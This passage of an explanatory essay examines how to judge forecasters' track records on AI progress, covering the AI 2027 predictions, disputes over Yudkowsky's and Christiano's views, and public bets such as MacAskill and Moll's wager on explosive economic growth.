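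A forecast's grade can also depend on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate that progress was at 65% of their scenario's pace is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead raises it to 75%, largely because seven of the fifteen are about computing power. On METR's time horizon, progress was at 104% of the pace in their forecasting model but 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

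*AI 2027 Tracker*, a 2026 list of 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, rates 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. It rates only four as behind and the other 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. An admirer could therefore report that 27 of the 31 graded predictions were going well, while a critic could report that just 14 of the 53 had come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made fewer predictions with dates, but critics have turned one of their claims into a test. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that it would by the end of November 2026, and would also have counted AI beating a respected forecasting site as success. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the site Metaculus, found AI systems close to the accuracy of the site's crowd but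 still behind its professional forecasters. On those results, Narayanan and Kapoor were narrowly right.

### Why claims of vindication are hard to judge

A vague statement can be counted as a successful prediction after the fact. In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast for advanced AI moved about five years earlier, and Yudkowsky asked whether the site could forecast where its own forecast would be in three years. When it moved earlier again the next month, he claimed a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre, another commenter on Jotto999's post, replied that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question. The success was also less impressive than it looked, because these forecasts fluctuate a lot. The median date for general AI was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 in September and later 2038.

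Selectively chosen examples mislead even when each is accurate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects dramatic beliefs of Yudkowsky's that turned out badly. Its author says openly that the aim was to highlight the negative side of Yudkowsky's record, since newcomers already knew the positive side. That is a fair purpose, but nobody can work out a success rate from a list of failures. A registry of bets listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won, but in one of them he had staked 1 against 20, and someone who takes such a bet usually expects to lose it.

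Some background views also make few near-term predictions. Christiano complained in *paulfchristiano's shortform* that the fast-takeoff view "practically just says 'anything goes'" until the end. He imagined Alice, who thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob, who thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time 0.5, the odds in favour of Alice's view have doubled, because Bob gave the world only a 50% chance of lasting that long. If it still exists at 0.9, the odds are ten times what they were at the start.

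Christiano thinks smooth progress counts against a fast takeoff in the same way. He is right if believers in a fast takeoff expected jumps along the way. If they expected smooth progress until AI began improving itself, that progress doesn't count against them, but they can't claim credit for it either. A view that implies little about the near term may still be true, but its supporters can't use it to build a good track record before the event it is about.

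### What a fair record would need

A fair record needs forecasts published in advance, each with a date, a measurable threshold and a probability. It should include every forecast a person made, along with their rival's scores on the same questions, and compare both people with a simple trend line. The two views must also differ on those questions.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) meets several of these conditions. In August the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't qualify. At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to gain if the chance of such growth is above 20%, or somewhat higher if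 money would matter less to them in such a rich economy.

One bet will not settle much. If MacAskill's side believed the chance of a boom was 30% and Moll's side believed it was 5%, a boom would favour MacAskill by six to one, but the absence of one would favour Moll by only 95 to 70. The result would also leave open how dangerous AI is, since the forecasters of 2023 disagreed about whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign.

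A convincing record therefore needs many questions. If one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 60% chance, another gives each 40%, and the true chance is 60%, it should take about 37 events for the record to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Questions about AI benchmarks are closely related, so it would take more of them.

Nobody could collect on a bet after humanity died out, but someone betting on extinction can be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. For someone who expects to survive, the bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Yudkowsky could have accepted those terms without being very worried about extinction by 2030, and his having to repay the money would be little evidence about the risk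 in later decades.
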